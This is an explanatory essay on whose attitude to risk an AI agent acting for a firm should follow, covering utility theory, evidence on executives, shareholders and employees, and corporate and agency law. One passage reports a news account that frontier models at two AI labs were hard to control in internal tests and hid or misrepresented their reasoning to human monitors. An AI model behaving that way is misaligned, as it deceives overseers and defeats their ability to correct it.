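# AI agents in organizations whose stakeholders disagree about acceptable risk

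## One AI agent and several views of acceptable risk

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone with little step-by-step supervision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a system in which a person describes a task in ordinary language and a language model decides during the work which actions to take, how many, and in what order. Firms let such agents query databases, run code and send email, and *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes agents that change a firm's official records without a human approving each step. Many of these actions have uncertain results, so an agent needs some rule for how much risk to accept. A firm's executives, shareholders, employees and regulators often disagree about what that rule should be. This kind of dispute is older than AI, and company law, finance and philosophy all have accounts of whose attitude to risk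 should govern when one person decides for others.

### Release tonight or wait

A payments firm might use an agent to maintain its transaction software. If the agent releases a new update tonight, there is a 90% chance that the firm gains $2m and a 10% chance that the update causes an outage costing $8m. If the agent waits for full testing, the firm is certain to gain $0.4m. Releasing tonight is better on average, because 0.9 × $2m − 0.1 × $8m = $1m. Waiting gives up $0.6m on average in return for certainty.

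The figures are invented, but firms do face this choice. In November 2026, outages hit US banks, airlines and government networks. Wall Street and National Security Agency sources told Congress that hurried system updates, meant to keep out AI-assisted attackers, had triggered the outages, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation for the bank's glitches, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Those firms had a harder problem than the one in the example, where waiting is safe, because each day of testing also left known security holes open.

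The agent acts for a principal, the person or body whose authority it works under. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 economic account of this relationship to AI agents. The account divides the cost of delegating into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (constraints on what it can do), and a residual loss from decisions the principal would have made differently. An agent whose attitude to risk differs from the principal's causes residual loss even if it is honest, competent and well informed.

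All of this assumes that someone has identified the principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests merely count. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the firm's decisions, whether or not the agent must obey that person. The payments firm's employees and its regulator are clearly stakeholders. The competing answers differ partly on whether a shareholder who never gives the agent an instruction is also a principal.

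### Measuring an attitude to risk

The $1m average is the expected value of releasing, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Few people choose by expected value alone when the stakes matter to them. McNamee and Celona's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) describes seminars in which senior executives bid for the right to toss a coin for a $200 prize. The toss has an expected value of $100, but most executives bid between $40 and $60.

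If someone values the toss exactly as much as a sure $60, their certainty equivalent for it is $60. The $40 gap between that and the toss's expected value of $100 is the risk premium. A person's risk attitude is how much average gain they will give up to avoid a spread of outcomes, or to obtain one. A risk-neutral person gives up none and values the toss at $100, and a risk-seeking person would pay more than $100.

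Expected utility theory explains these bids by assigning each outcome a utility, a number for how much it is worth to the person choosing, and averaging the utilities instead of the dollars. If the utility curve flattens as gains grow and steepens as losses grow, losing a dollar matters more to the person than winning one, so they are risk averse. The theory assumes that preferences follow a few consistency rules. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C; someone who breaks this rule can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. McNamee and Celona prove that anyone who follows all the rules chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility curve. People often break the rules, and some rival theories instead give bad outcomes extra weight directly.

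For business decisions, analysts commonly use an exponential curve, u(x) = −exp(−x/ρ), where x is the money gained or lost and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is a sum of money, roughly the largest r at which a person would still accept a 50-50 gamble of gaining r or losing r/2. Someone with a risk tolerance of $5m would just about accept an even chance of winning $5m or losing $2.5m.

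The certainty equivalent follows in one step. A sure amount CE has utility −exp(−CE/ρ). The gamble has expected utility −E[exp(−x/ρ)], where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Setting the two equal and solving gives

CE = −ρ ln E[exp(−x/ρ)]

With ρ at $10m, the $2m gain becomes exp(−0.2), or 0.819, and the $8m loss becomes exp(0.8), or 2.226. Their average, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.959. Multiplying its natural logarithm, −0.041, by −$10m gives $0.41m, slightly more than the $0.4m from waiting.

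| Risk tolerance (ρ) | Certainty equivalent of releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | −$0.47m | Wait |
| $10m | $0.41m | Release, barely |
| $20m | $0.74m | Release |
| $100m | $0.95m | Release |
| $1bn | almost $1m | Release |

The best choice changes at a risk tolerance of about $9.8m, so for this decision the agent needs to know only whether its principal's tolerance is above or below that figure. McNamee and Celona recommend looking for this kind of threshold because people find their own risk tolerance hard to state. The president of their example company, Positronics, got widely varying answers when he tried to estimate his. His analysts recalculated the decision over a range of tolerances and found that the same bid stayed best down to about $120,000.

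A popular shortcut subtracts the variance (a measure of spread) divided by 2ρ from the expected value. It works well when the stakes are small relative to ρ. For the update, with a variance of 9 in units of millions squared, it gives $0.955m at a tolerance of $100m, which is nearly exact. But it puts the flip point at $4.5m, so an agent that used it for a principal with a tolerance of $5m would release when it should wait. The exponential curve is also an approximation, and McNamee and Celona trust it only while no outcome is much larger than the risk tolerance. An $8m loss against a tolerance of $5m already strains that limit, so the −$0.47m in the table clearly favors waiting, but its second decimal means little.

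### Four parties

A founder-executive wants the firm to act with a risk tolerance of $5m, while a diversified pension fund that owns shares in the firm wants it to use $1bn. Each figure is the investor's target risk tolerance for the firm, calculated by dividing the investor's own risk tolerance by the fraction of the firm that the investor owns. According to the table, the founder wants the agent to wait and the fund wants it to release.

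If the agent releases, the founder is worse off by the equivalent of $0.87m, the difference between −$0.47m and the sure $0.4m from waiting. If it waits, then in the fund's view the firm forgoes about $0.6m.

The employees gain nothing from an early release, and some of them may lose their jobs if it causes an outage. Waiting avoids that danger, so they would prefer it whatever their attitude to risk.

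The regulator allows at most a 5% chance of an outage. This is a risk limit, a ceiling on the probability or size of a harm. It prohibits a release with a 10% chance of an outage, whether the release would earn $2m or $200m. Under a risk tolerance, by contrast, a larger gain can always justify somewhat more risk.

Whether the founder and the fund disagree depends on the probability of an outage. With the payoffs fixed, the founder would release at any probability below about 5.9%, and the fund at any probability below about 15.9%. If further testing brought the probability down to 3%, both would want the release and the regulator would permit it, but the employees would still prefer to wait.

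### Three kinds of disagreement

People who agree that the agent should wait can have different reasons. A risk-neutral person would wait if they thought the chance of an outage was above 16%, because the average gain from releasing would then fall below $0.4m. They would also wait if they accepted the firm's 10% estimate but thought an outage would cost more than $14m. Someone who accepts both of the firm's estimates has a reason to wait only if their risk tolerance is below $9.8m.

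Disagreement over probabilities is easy to mistake for caution. At Positronics, managers discarded ventures they thought were too risky for the president. When analysts drew up his utility curve, they found that he was willing to take much greater risks than the managers had supposed. He had often turned ventures down because he thought the optimists presenting them had overstated the chance of success. An AI agent that inferred his risk tolerance from his refusals would have made the same mistake as the managers. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tries to avoid a similar confusion when measuring AI models. It separates a model's estimate of the danger in a situation from its subsequent decision, and measures risk attitude only in the decision step.

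Stakeholders also often disagree about how bad the outcomes are. The $8m is what an outage costs the firm. It doesn't include the harm to an employee who loses their job, and it may not include the harm to a customer whose rent payment fails. Someone who counts those harms can be risk neutral and still want the agent to wait.

People who agree on how good and how likely each outcome is can still disagree about which risks to take. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, and both are certain they can get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. To choose a restaurant for each of them,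 an AI assistant would need to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes and estimates.

Kate may simply value reliability more than Nate does, in which case the two disagree about outcomes after all. It is hard to tell from choices alone whether people differ in how they value outcomes or in how they feel about risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, point out that someone who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a much larger one may dislike risk, or may just have no use for that much money. Economic models often combine both in a single parameter, such as ρ. The founder's $5m could reflect a dislike of risk, or the fact that an $8m loss would ruin the founder.

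The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. Better testing can narrow a dispute about probabilities, and a fuller count of the costs can narrow a dispute about outcomes. Neither remedy resolves what the agent should do when everyone accepts the same figures but wants different things. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, isolates that case by assuming that managers and shareholders agree on all the probabilities. In the payments example, the founder and the fund likewise both accept the 10% and the $8m.

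### One attitude, many decisions

Firms have long lived with such differences, partly because their decisions are spread over many people. Smith notes that managers in the same company can vary considerably in risk tolerance, so one unit may turn down an investment that others would accept. An AI agent can remove that inconsistency by applying one risk tolerance to every update, refund and supplier contract it handles, but this also removes the averaging-out that comes with many different managers. Over a hundred independent updates like this one, the firm forgoes $60m on average if the agent always waits, and should expect about ten outages if it always releases. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the problem with always waiting through retirement savings, where someone who picks the safe option for every investment will almost certainly end up with much less than someone whose portfolio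 includes riskier ones.

Existing controls are poorly suited to this situation. Conventional risk management assesses each new activity before it starts, with its scope fully listed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this approach does not work for a general-purpose agent. Firms usually respond by confining the agent to narrow tasks. The paper suggests that the agent could instead submit its plans for approval, or that the firm could extend its trust gradually, as it would with an apprentice, although an AI system cannot answer for its mistakes as an apprentice can.

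If the firm leaves the matter unsettled, the agent's behavior will still not be neutral, because models have risk attitudes of their own. Mikaelson and colleagues found that leading 2026 models mostly choose by expected value, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is more cautious. An agent that chose by expected value would release the update tonight, as the pension fund wants, even if nobody had consulted the fund.

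### The competing answers

Four answers compete, and each applies only within the law:

- The agent should act on the risk tolerance of whoever has the authority to make the decision, so it waits if that person is the founder.
- The agent should use the shareholders' risk tolerance, which for well-diversified owners such as the pension fund means releasing.
- The agent should combine the risk attitudes of everyone with a stake, and its choice then depends on how much weight each of them gets.
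- The agent should favour the people who bear the losses, and the employees' exposure then counts heavily in favour of waiting.

If the regulator's 5% limit is binding law, it forbids tonight's release under all four, but it would not end the dispute. An update with a 4% chance of a $20m outage and a 96% chance of a $2m gain is within the limit, yet by the same formula it is worth about −$5.2m to the founder and $1.11m to the fund.

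## How executives, shareholders and employees differ over risk, and why

Stakeholders in real companies can differ over risk as widely as the founder and the pension fund do. Researchers have measured executives' risk tolerances since the 1960s, usually by asking them about hypothetical investments. A large company can hardly survey all its shareholders this way, so much of what economists know about owners and employees comes from theory and from how firms behave when ownership, job security or board seats change.

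### Executives in the same company

In a well-known study published in 1966, Ralph Swalm of Syracuse University put hypothetical choices to about 100 executives and drew a utility curve for each from the answers. The executives turned down gambles that looked attractive for their companies. Swalm concluded that his findings "do not portray the risk-takers we hear so much of in industrial ...". Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman repeated this conclusion in a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article (reposted by Low, 2020) and said that their own research showed the same pattern.

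Spetzler (1968) interviewed 36 executives at one company, from the president down to staff who evaluated investments. The company, which he called "Gamma Industrial" to disguise it, had annual sales of about $2bn. He offered each executive 40 hypothetical projects, half costing $3m and half costing $50m. Each project would either succeed or fail, with a stated gain or loss. Spetzler lowered the probability of success until the executive was indifferent between investing and not investing. He asked for the answers they would recommend as company policy, which could differ from how they decided at the time.

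One of the $50m projects would end in a net gain of $30m or a net loss of $25m, so it breaks even on average if the chance of success is 45%. The executives had worked together for years, yet some wanted a chance only slightly above that and the most cautious wanted 95%. On the exponential utility curve, someone who needs a 50% chance has a risk tolerance of about $150m, compared with about $8m for someone who needs 95%. Their answers diverged more as the stakes grew, and a few who thought of themselves as risk takers found that most of their colleagues would take more risk than they would.

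About six months later, Spetzler interviewed the seven top executives again, and their answers had changed little. The middle managers he retested gave answers closer to the first-round average, which they had seen in his report. This suggests that some of them were looking for a company line to follow.

The seven then met twice to agree on a policy. For investments of around $300,000 they provisionally chose risk neutrality, although only one of them had chosen it when answering alone. For larger investments they also chose more risk than their average individual answer implied. But committees can also become more cautious. *Financial Policies and Internal Governance with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Chen and Lambrecht, 2019) cites experiments by Shupp and Williams (2007) in which groups were less cautious than the average individual when the risk was low but more cautious when it was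 high.

Gamma's decisions on small projects were more conservative than its leaders' answers suggested. Spetzler suspected that subordinates were dropping many risky proposals before top management saw them. As at Positronics, an AI agent could not have inferred the leaders' risk tolerance from the company's past decisions.

### The rules of thumb and their evidence

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, reported in 1988 that the top executives he interviewed typically had risk tolerances of about one-sixth of their company's book equity (the shareholders' stake as recorded in the accounts). *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) gives the figures behind this ratio, which come from three oil and chemical companies that Howard assessed in the mid-1970s.

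| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | $150m | $1bn | $2bn |
| Book equity | $1bn | $6.5bn | $12bn |
| Market value of equity | $0.94bn | $4.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Tolerance as share of book equity | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Tolerance as share of market value | 16% | 22% | 20% |

McNamee and Celona, who worked with Howard, compared the same three tolerances with the companies' market values and recommended a risk tolerance of about 20% of market value. Their rule and Howard's, both based on the same data, agreed in the 1970s because these companies' shares were worth less than their book equity. By 2006 the average company in the Dow Jones index was worth about 3.6 times its book equity, and the two rules gave very different results.

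Bickel applied two rules of thumb for a company's risk tolerance to ExxonMobil's 2005 accounts. One-sixth of book equity gave $18.5bn, and one-fifth of market value gave $70.4bn. He also applied a third rule, a quarter of the annual exploration budget, which gave $241m. Walls, Morahan and Dyer had derived that rule in 1995 from interviews at Phillips Petroleum, and they meant it for an exploration unit, not a whole company. An agent evaluating an oil well with a $500m downside would often decide differently under the third rule than under either of the others.

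Walls and Dyer (1996) estimated risk tolerance from the investments that oil and gas firms had actually made, rather than from interviews. Smith notes that their estimates were much smaller than Howard's. Walls and Dyer also proposed that tolerance grows more slowly than firm size, following R = aSᵇ, where R is risk tolerance, S is the firm's size, a is a constant and b is between 0 and 1. If b were 0.5, a firm four times as large would have only twice the tolerance. Setting tolerance at a fixed percentage of firm value would then overstate it for large firms or understate it for small ones.

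The gap between the interviews and the observed investments could mean that executives are bolder in hypothetical choices than in real ones, or that subordinates filter out risky projects, as at Gamma. It could also mean that a single risk tolerance describes managers poorly. March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) reviewed studies of how managers think about risk and concluded that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability. If a manager pays little attention to whether the chance of an outage is 5% or 10%, an interviewer can still get a number for the manager's risk tolerance, but it won't reflect a stable trade-off.

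### Why a person's position matters

The simplest explanation for why executives and shareholders differ over risk is that they have different shares of their wealth in the firm. Smith calculates that a manager who has all their wealth in the firm, and whose own risk tolerance is one-sixth of that wealth, would want the firm's risk tolerance to be one-sixth of its value, which is close to Howard's figure. An investor whose own tolerance is also one-sixth of their wealth, but who has only 5% of that wealth in the firm, would want the firm's tolerance to be more than three times its value. Two people with the same attitude to risk can therefore give the agent opposite instructions.

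Executives' future salaries and reputations depend on the firm, as does the value of their shares. According to Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020), a top manager may personally prefer minor tweaks to existing products, imitations of competitors' products and cost-cutting to trying something new. In a 1986 model by Holmström and Ricart i Costa, one reason is that a project's outcome reveals how able the manager is. If pay tracks apparent ability, a risk-averse manager vetoes too many projects for fear of a bad result. The manager wants to undertake too many if pay can rise after a success but cannot fall after a failure.

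Caution of this kind isn't necessarily a sign of disloyalty, because shareholders may have agreed to pay for it. Bickel works through a model in which shareholders are risk neutral but cannot observe how hard the chief executive works, so they pay a fixed sum plus a share s of the firm's results. A larger share motivates more effort, but it also exposes a risk-averse executive to more risk, for which the shareholders must compensate them. The best share is

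s = β²R_A / (β²R_A + 2kσ²)

where R_A is the executive's risk tolerance, β is how much the result improves with effort, k is how costly effort is to the executive, and σ² is the variance of the result. As variance rises, the best share falls and the executive works less hard. Uncertainty therefore costs the shareholders money even though they don't mind it in itself, and they behave as if they had a risk tolerance of

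R = R_A / s

If a chief executive has a personal risk tolerance of $5m and gains or loses $25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, the risk tolerance they would apply to the company's decisions, R, is $200m. If they gain or lose only $3.25 per $1,000, R is about $1.5bn. Both sensitivities are realistic. Jensen and Murphy found a median of $3.25 among 1,688 chief executives between 1974 and 1986, and Hall and Liebman found a mean of $25 and a median of about $6 at 478 large companies between 1980 and 1994.

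Bickel then tested whether this effect could account for the rules of thumb. Using 2005 data on chief executives in oil and gas, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, he estimated tolerances of 4% to 20% of market value for some companies and around five times market value for others. The results depend heavily on how risk averse the executives are and how much of their wealth is in company stock, and no one knows either figure precisely. He concluded that the model partly supports the 20% rule but that 20% is probably at the low end.

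Executives' personal exposure explains the low tolerances they reported better than the firm's own finances do, though not completely. A firm might be cautious to avoid the costs of financial distress or the need to raise expensive outside money after a loss. Bickel found that neither motive produces tolerances as low as the executives reported. Even if every extra dollar of outside finance cost the firm another dollar, the tolerance would still be at least about 37% of market value.

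McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* defends some of this caution, arguing that chief executives should be risk averse about very large, one-off investments because failure could put the whole company in distress. Few of the decisions an AI agent would usually handle are of this kind.

Employees are in a weaker position than executives. They cannot spread their risk across what Treynor and Black called a "portfolio of employers", and most receive a wage that does not grow when a gamble pays off. If the firm fails, they may face a long job search and a lower salary, and some also lose pension savings held in the employer's shares. Bickel notes that employees with other options may demand higher pay in advance for working at a risky firm, so shareholders bear part of the cost. Employees without other options bear the cost themselves.

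### Evidence from firms' behavior

If executives want less risk because their wealth is in the firm, the most exposed executives should do the most to reduce it. May (1995) found that chief executives with a larger fraction of their wealth in the firm were more likely to buy companies that made its results less variable. The chief executives in the study held about a third of their wealth in the firm on average. But executives choose how much stock to keep, so the correlation could partly reflect temperament.

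Amihud and Lev had looked for a similar motive in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* (1981). Shareholders can spread their own money across industries, so they gain little when a company diversifies on their behalf, but its managers gain safer jobs. Amihud and Lev found that large US companies effectively controlled by their managers made more acquisitions in unrelated industries than those with a dominant owner. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin re-examined the link in 1998 and found little support for it, so the 1981 finding is weak evidence on its own.

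Gormley and Matsa's *Playing It Safe?* (2016) provides a better test because it studies a change that individual managers mostly did not choose. Many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from losing their jobs to a buyer. After these laws took effect, managers reduced their firms' share volatility and risk of distress in ways that destroyed value. For example, they made diversifying acquisitions that lowered their own firms' share prices on announcement, mainly at firms whose managers had the most to gain from lower risk. The results suggest that giving managers more stock, which shareholders often do to align managers' interests with their own, makes this problem worse.

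Executives' temperaments affect how much risk they take, as does their exposure. Chen and Lambrecht cite a 2013 study by Graham, Harvey and Puri, who found that more risk-tolerant chief executives make more acquisitions. They also cite a 2010 study by Chava and Purnanandam, who found that finance chiefs have more influence than chief executives over some decisions, such as how soon the firm's debt falls due. A firm's attitude to risk can therefore depend on which executive handles the question. An AI agent that works for both the finance department and the chief executive's office may encounter two different attitudes to risk.

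Evidence on employees comes partly from Germany, where the law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board once a company has more than 2,000 domestic employees. *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* (Lin, Schmid and Xuan, 2018) used this threshold and found that these companies borrowed more, though one might expect them to borrow less if employees opposed all risk. Lin, Schmid and Xuan favor the explanation that employees and lenders both want stable profits, so lenders offer better terms to companies where employees have a strong voice. Employees' caution can therefore make the business safer while the company takes on more debt, which makes a company's debt a poor measure of whose attitude to risk prevails.

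### When owners and managers seek risk

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not owe the firm's remaining debts. This matters mainly when a firm is close to insolvency. Suppose the payments firm's assets exceed its debts by only $1m, and the chance of an outage is 30% instead of 10%. Releasing the update would then lose the firm $1m on average. If the firm waits, the shareholders' stake rises to $1.4m. If it releases the update, they have a 70% chance of a $3m stake and a 30% chance of nothing, worth $2.1m on average. Risk-neutral shareholders would choose the release because creditors would absorb $7m of the loss from an outage.

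Lenders anticipate such gambles. As Bickel describes, they write contracts that limit further borrowing or dividends, and tighten the terms as the firm's position worsens. Insured depositors have less reason to watch a bank this closely, so regulators try to do it for them. Laeven and Levine, in *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009), compared banks in 48 countries and found that those with more powerful shareholders took more risk. They also found that the same kind of regulation could be associated with more risk at one bank and less at another, depending on how concentrated the shareholdings were.

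Stock options can also push managers toward risk, since an option gains value when the share price rises above a set level but cannot fall below zero. An executive whose options are worthless has little to lose from a gamble. But if the share price is already far above the set level, the options behave much like ordinary shares, and the executive has wealth to protect. The causation can also run the other way, because managers who are already bold may choose risky pay. In Chen and Lambrecht's model, the least risk-averse members of a group end up with the pay that has the most upside and downside.

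In the same model, the more cautious members have more influence when the firm is in trouble, which is the opposite of what would happen at the near-insolvent payments firm. The results differ because Chen and Lambrecht assume that the firm continually adjusts its borrowing to ensure it can always repay its lenders, which means its owners can never gamble with lenders' money.

Executives also take risks to avoid losses, whatever their pay. Wehrung's *Risk taking over gains and losses* reviews several studies in which experienced executives preferred a gamble to a certain loss, as long as the worst outcome would not ruin the firm. Fishburn and Kochenberger found the same tendency when they reanalyzed utility curves from earlier studies, including Swalm's. The executives who seemed cautious about new projects may therefore have been willing to gamble when facing a loss. The exponential curve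 cannot represent such a person, because any positive risk tolerance makes it risk averse for both gains and losses. An agent that used it would accept a certain $1m loss when its principal would rather take an even chance of losing $2m or nothing.

### Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies that build AI agents are divided internally over much larger risks. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24, 2026), Mills reported that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for human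 monitors.

The employees disagree among themselves. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. These accounts come from sources rather than a survey, so they don't show what share of the workforce holds each view.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Employees often want less risk than owners and their representatives do, usually because their wages and careers depend on the firm, but these employees worry mainly about whether anyone can control the models. Many of the people a release could harm neither work for the companies nor own shares in them. Part of the dispute is about probabilities, since some employees expect researchers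 to find a fix and others do not.

Executives at both companies have publicly acknowledged the danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about pacing frontier AI development. In response to the Axios report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more time for security. The spokesperson added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

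## The view that the agent should follow whoever is authorised to decide

The first of the four answers is that an AI agent should find out who has authority over a decision and act on that person's or body's tolerance for risk, rather than work out for itself how much weight each stakeholder deserves. A firm whose executives, owners and employees disagree about risk already has a way to settle the matter. Directors vote, executives decide within the powers the directors give them, and managers decide within narrower powers.

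The main argument for this view is that the firm has already weighed its stakeholders' views through its own decision procedure. Suppose the payments firm's board hears the founder argue for a risk tolerance of $5m and the pension fund argue for $1bn, then votes for $12m. At $12m, tonight's update has a certainty equivalent of about $0.53m, more than the $0.4m from waiting, so the agent should release it. An agent that averaged the board's $12m with the founder's $5m would use $8.5m and wait, which would count the founder's caution twice and override the board's vote.

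Accountability is another reason for the agent to defer to whoever is authorised to decide. Shareholders can replace directors and directors can dismiss an executive, but nobody chose the agent to represent them. An agent that gave weight to every preference it encountered would also be easy to manipulate, since anyone able to email it could ask for more or less caution.

Neither argument assumes that the board chose well. If the agent applies the board's policy faithfully, the board can see the results and correct the policy. An agent that quietly applies a different policy leads the board to false conclusions about its own, as may have happened to the leaders of Gamma Industrial when subordinates dropped risky proposals before the leaders saw them. The case for following the board is weaker with respect to people who have no say in its decisions, such as the customers whose payments would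 fail in an outage.

### From the charter to the agent

A company's authority to take risks starts with the statute and charter that create it, and most of that authority goes to the board. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, a basic rule is that directors manage the company and shareholders do not. The board appoints officers and delegates powers to them, and they delegate some of those powers further, often through a written schedule of approval limits. The payments firm's schedule might look like this:

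| Who decides | Source of the authority | Largest loss they may risk on one release |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Statute and charter | Any lawful amount |
| Chief executive | Board resolution | $20m |
| Head of engineering | Chief executive's delegation | $5m |
| AI agent | Head of engineering's settings | $0.5m |

Nobody can delegate more authority than they have. Tonight's update could cost the firm $8m, which is more than the head of engineering is authorised to risk, so the head of engineering can neither release it nor authorise the agent to do so. The decision belongs to the founder, who is the chief executive.

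If the board has adopted a tolerance of $20m as company policy, the founder's job is to apply that figure rather than their own $5m, and the update should go out. If the board has adopted no figure, the founder's own judgment applies, and the agent should wait. The agent therefore needs to know who set the policy as well as who can approve the release.

On this view, the pension fund can vote for different directors but cannot tell the agent what to do, because it is not one of the agent's principals.

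### Why courts leave risk to directors

The Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re Citigroup* (2009) shows how much freedom directors have in choosing a level of risk. Citigroup had lost heavily on securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). Shareholders sued the directors, pointing to warning signs such as the falling housing market, the rise in foreclosures from 2006 and the bankruptcies of several subprime lenders. They argued that directors who knew of these signs and kept the exposure must have been ignoring their duties.

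The court rejected the argument under the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. To overcome it, a plaintiff must usually show that the directors were disloyal or grossly negligent in how they reached the decision. Judges do not assess whether the decision was a good one. Citigroup's charter also exempted its directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the shareholders needed to show bad faith. But the bank had a board committee responsible for overseeing risk, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007, and the shareholders could not say what was wrong with it.

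The court treated choosing risk as central to a director's job, which it described as "deciding how the company will evaluate the trade-off between risk and return". It also doubted that judges could review such choices fairly. Someone who knows about a loss tends to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and a sensible gamble that failed can look like a foolish one. In a footnote, the court asked why directors liable for failing to predict the crash would not also be liable for failing to profit from it.

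The protection does not cover fraud or knowing violations of the law. The court contrasted Citigroup with the insurer AIG, where shareholders had alleged widespread financial fraud involving senior managers. According to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), one claim against Citigroup's directors survived, but it concerned the $68m severance package they approved for the former chief executive, Charles Prince.

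If the payments firm's board had informed itself and acted in good faith, a Delaware court would be very unlikely to penalise it for choosing a tolerance of $5m, $20m or $1bn. This gives the authority view limited support. The rule determines when directors must pay damages, and the court defended it partly because judges can hardly ever tell whether directors evaluated a risk properly. A board can therefore have full legal authority to set a tolerance that serves the company badly.

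The rule also presumes that somebody made a decision. The opinion distinguishes a board decision that turns out badly from an "unconsidered failure of the board to act". Directors who never discuss how much risk their AI agents may take are closer to the second case. Even then they would seldom be liable, because such a claim requires bad faith. But an agent meant to follow the board's risk attitude would find none, and would fall back on whatever attitude its model already had.

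Delaware's statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully selected experts. The list describes records and people, so it is unclear whether it would cover a risk assessment that an AI agent wrote and nobody checked. A board would be safer if a named officer reviewed the assessment and presented it.

### What agency law expects

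Company law gives little guidance on how someone lower in the organization should interpret an instruction. On that question, US courts often turn to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law on people who act for others. Under the Restatement, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

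An agent has actual authority to do something if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said and done that the principal wants it done. This authority extends to steps the principal never mentioned. In a teaching example from Open Casebook, Paul tells Adam to auction some miniature figurines, and Adam may accept bids because accepting bids is part of auctioning. By the same reasoning, an instruction to keep the payment software up to date covers running tests and scheduling releases. It is much less clear that the instruction covers a one-in-ten chance of an $8m outage, because the size of a risk is evidence about whether the principal meant to allow it.

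Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a harder instruction, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1m within a few months on a retail web platform. No cautious strategy could achieve that, so the user seems to have accepted a great deal of risk, but may not have accepted every risk that would help. Kolt asks what implicit limits apply and how often the agent should seek consent. Under the Restatement's test, which sets no numerical limit, the agent should infer the principal's risk attitude from everything it knows about the principal, including what the principal said on other occasions.

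Under the Restatement, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the payments firm gave its agent standing permission to release updates overnight, and similar updates then caused outages at three other banks, the agent should stop and check.

Under the Restatement, an agent must comply, within its authority, with all lawful instructions from the principal and the people the principal designates, even if the agent considers them too cautious or too risky. If the founder tells the agent to wait when releasing is the better choice under the board's $20m tolerance, the agent should wait, because the founder has the power to hold back a release. The agent should also tell the founder that the instruction departs from the board's policy.

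When two executives give opposite instructions, the agent still has only one principal, the firm, because both speak for it. Suppose the finance chief says to wait and the head of product says to release. The agent should follow whichever of them the firm has put in charge of releases. If the firm has put neither or both in charge, the agent should take the conflict to someone who outranks them rather than choose a compromise, which it has no authority to do.

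Two firms that jointly appoint one agent are in a different position, because each is a principal. In a transaction between them, the agent must deal fairly and in good faith with both and tell each the relevant facts. The Restatement gives no formula for combining what they want.

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and the law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. The 2025 version of *Governing AI Agents* describes this as the apparent consensus, though it cites scholars who disagree, including Chopra and White. It also suggests a compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy. For now, an AI agent owes no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit), a court cannot make it pay damages, and companies and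 people are responsible for its mistakes.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, recommend using agency law as a specification of the harms engineers should prevent and the goals they should meet. Human agents stay within their authority partly because they fear being fired or sued. For software, Desai and Riedl would rely more on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. An API can reject a request that lies outside the agent's authority. They argue that such controls may be stronger than the discipline the law imposes on people.

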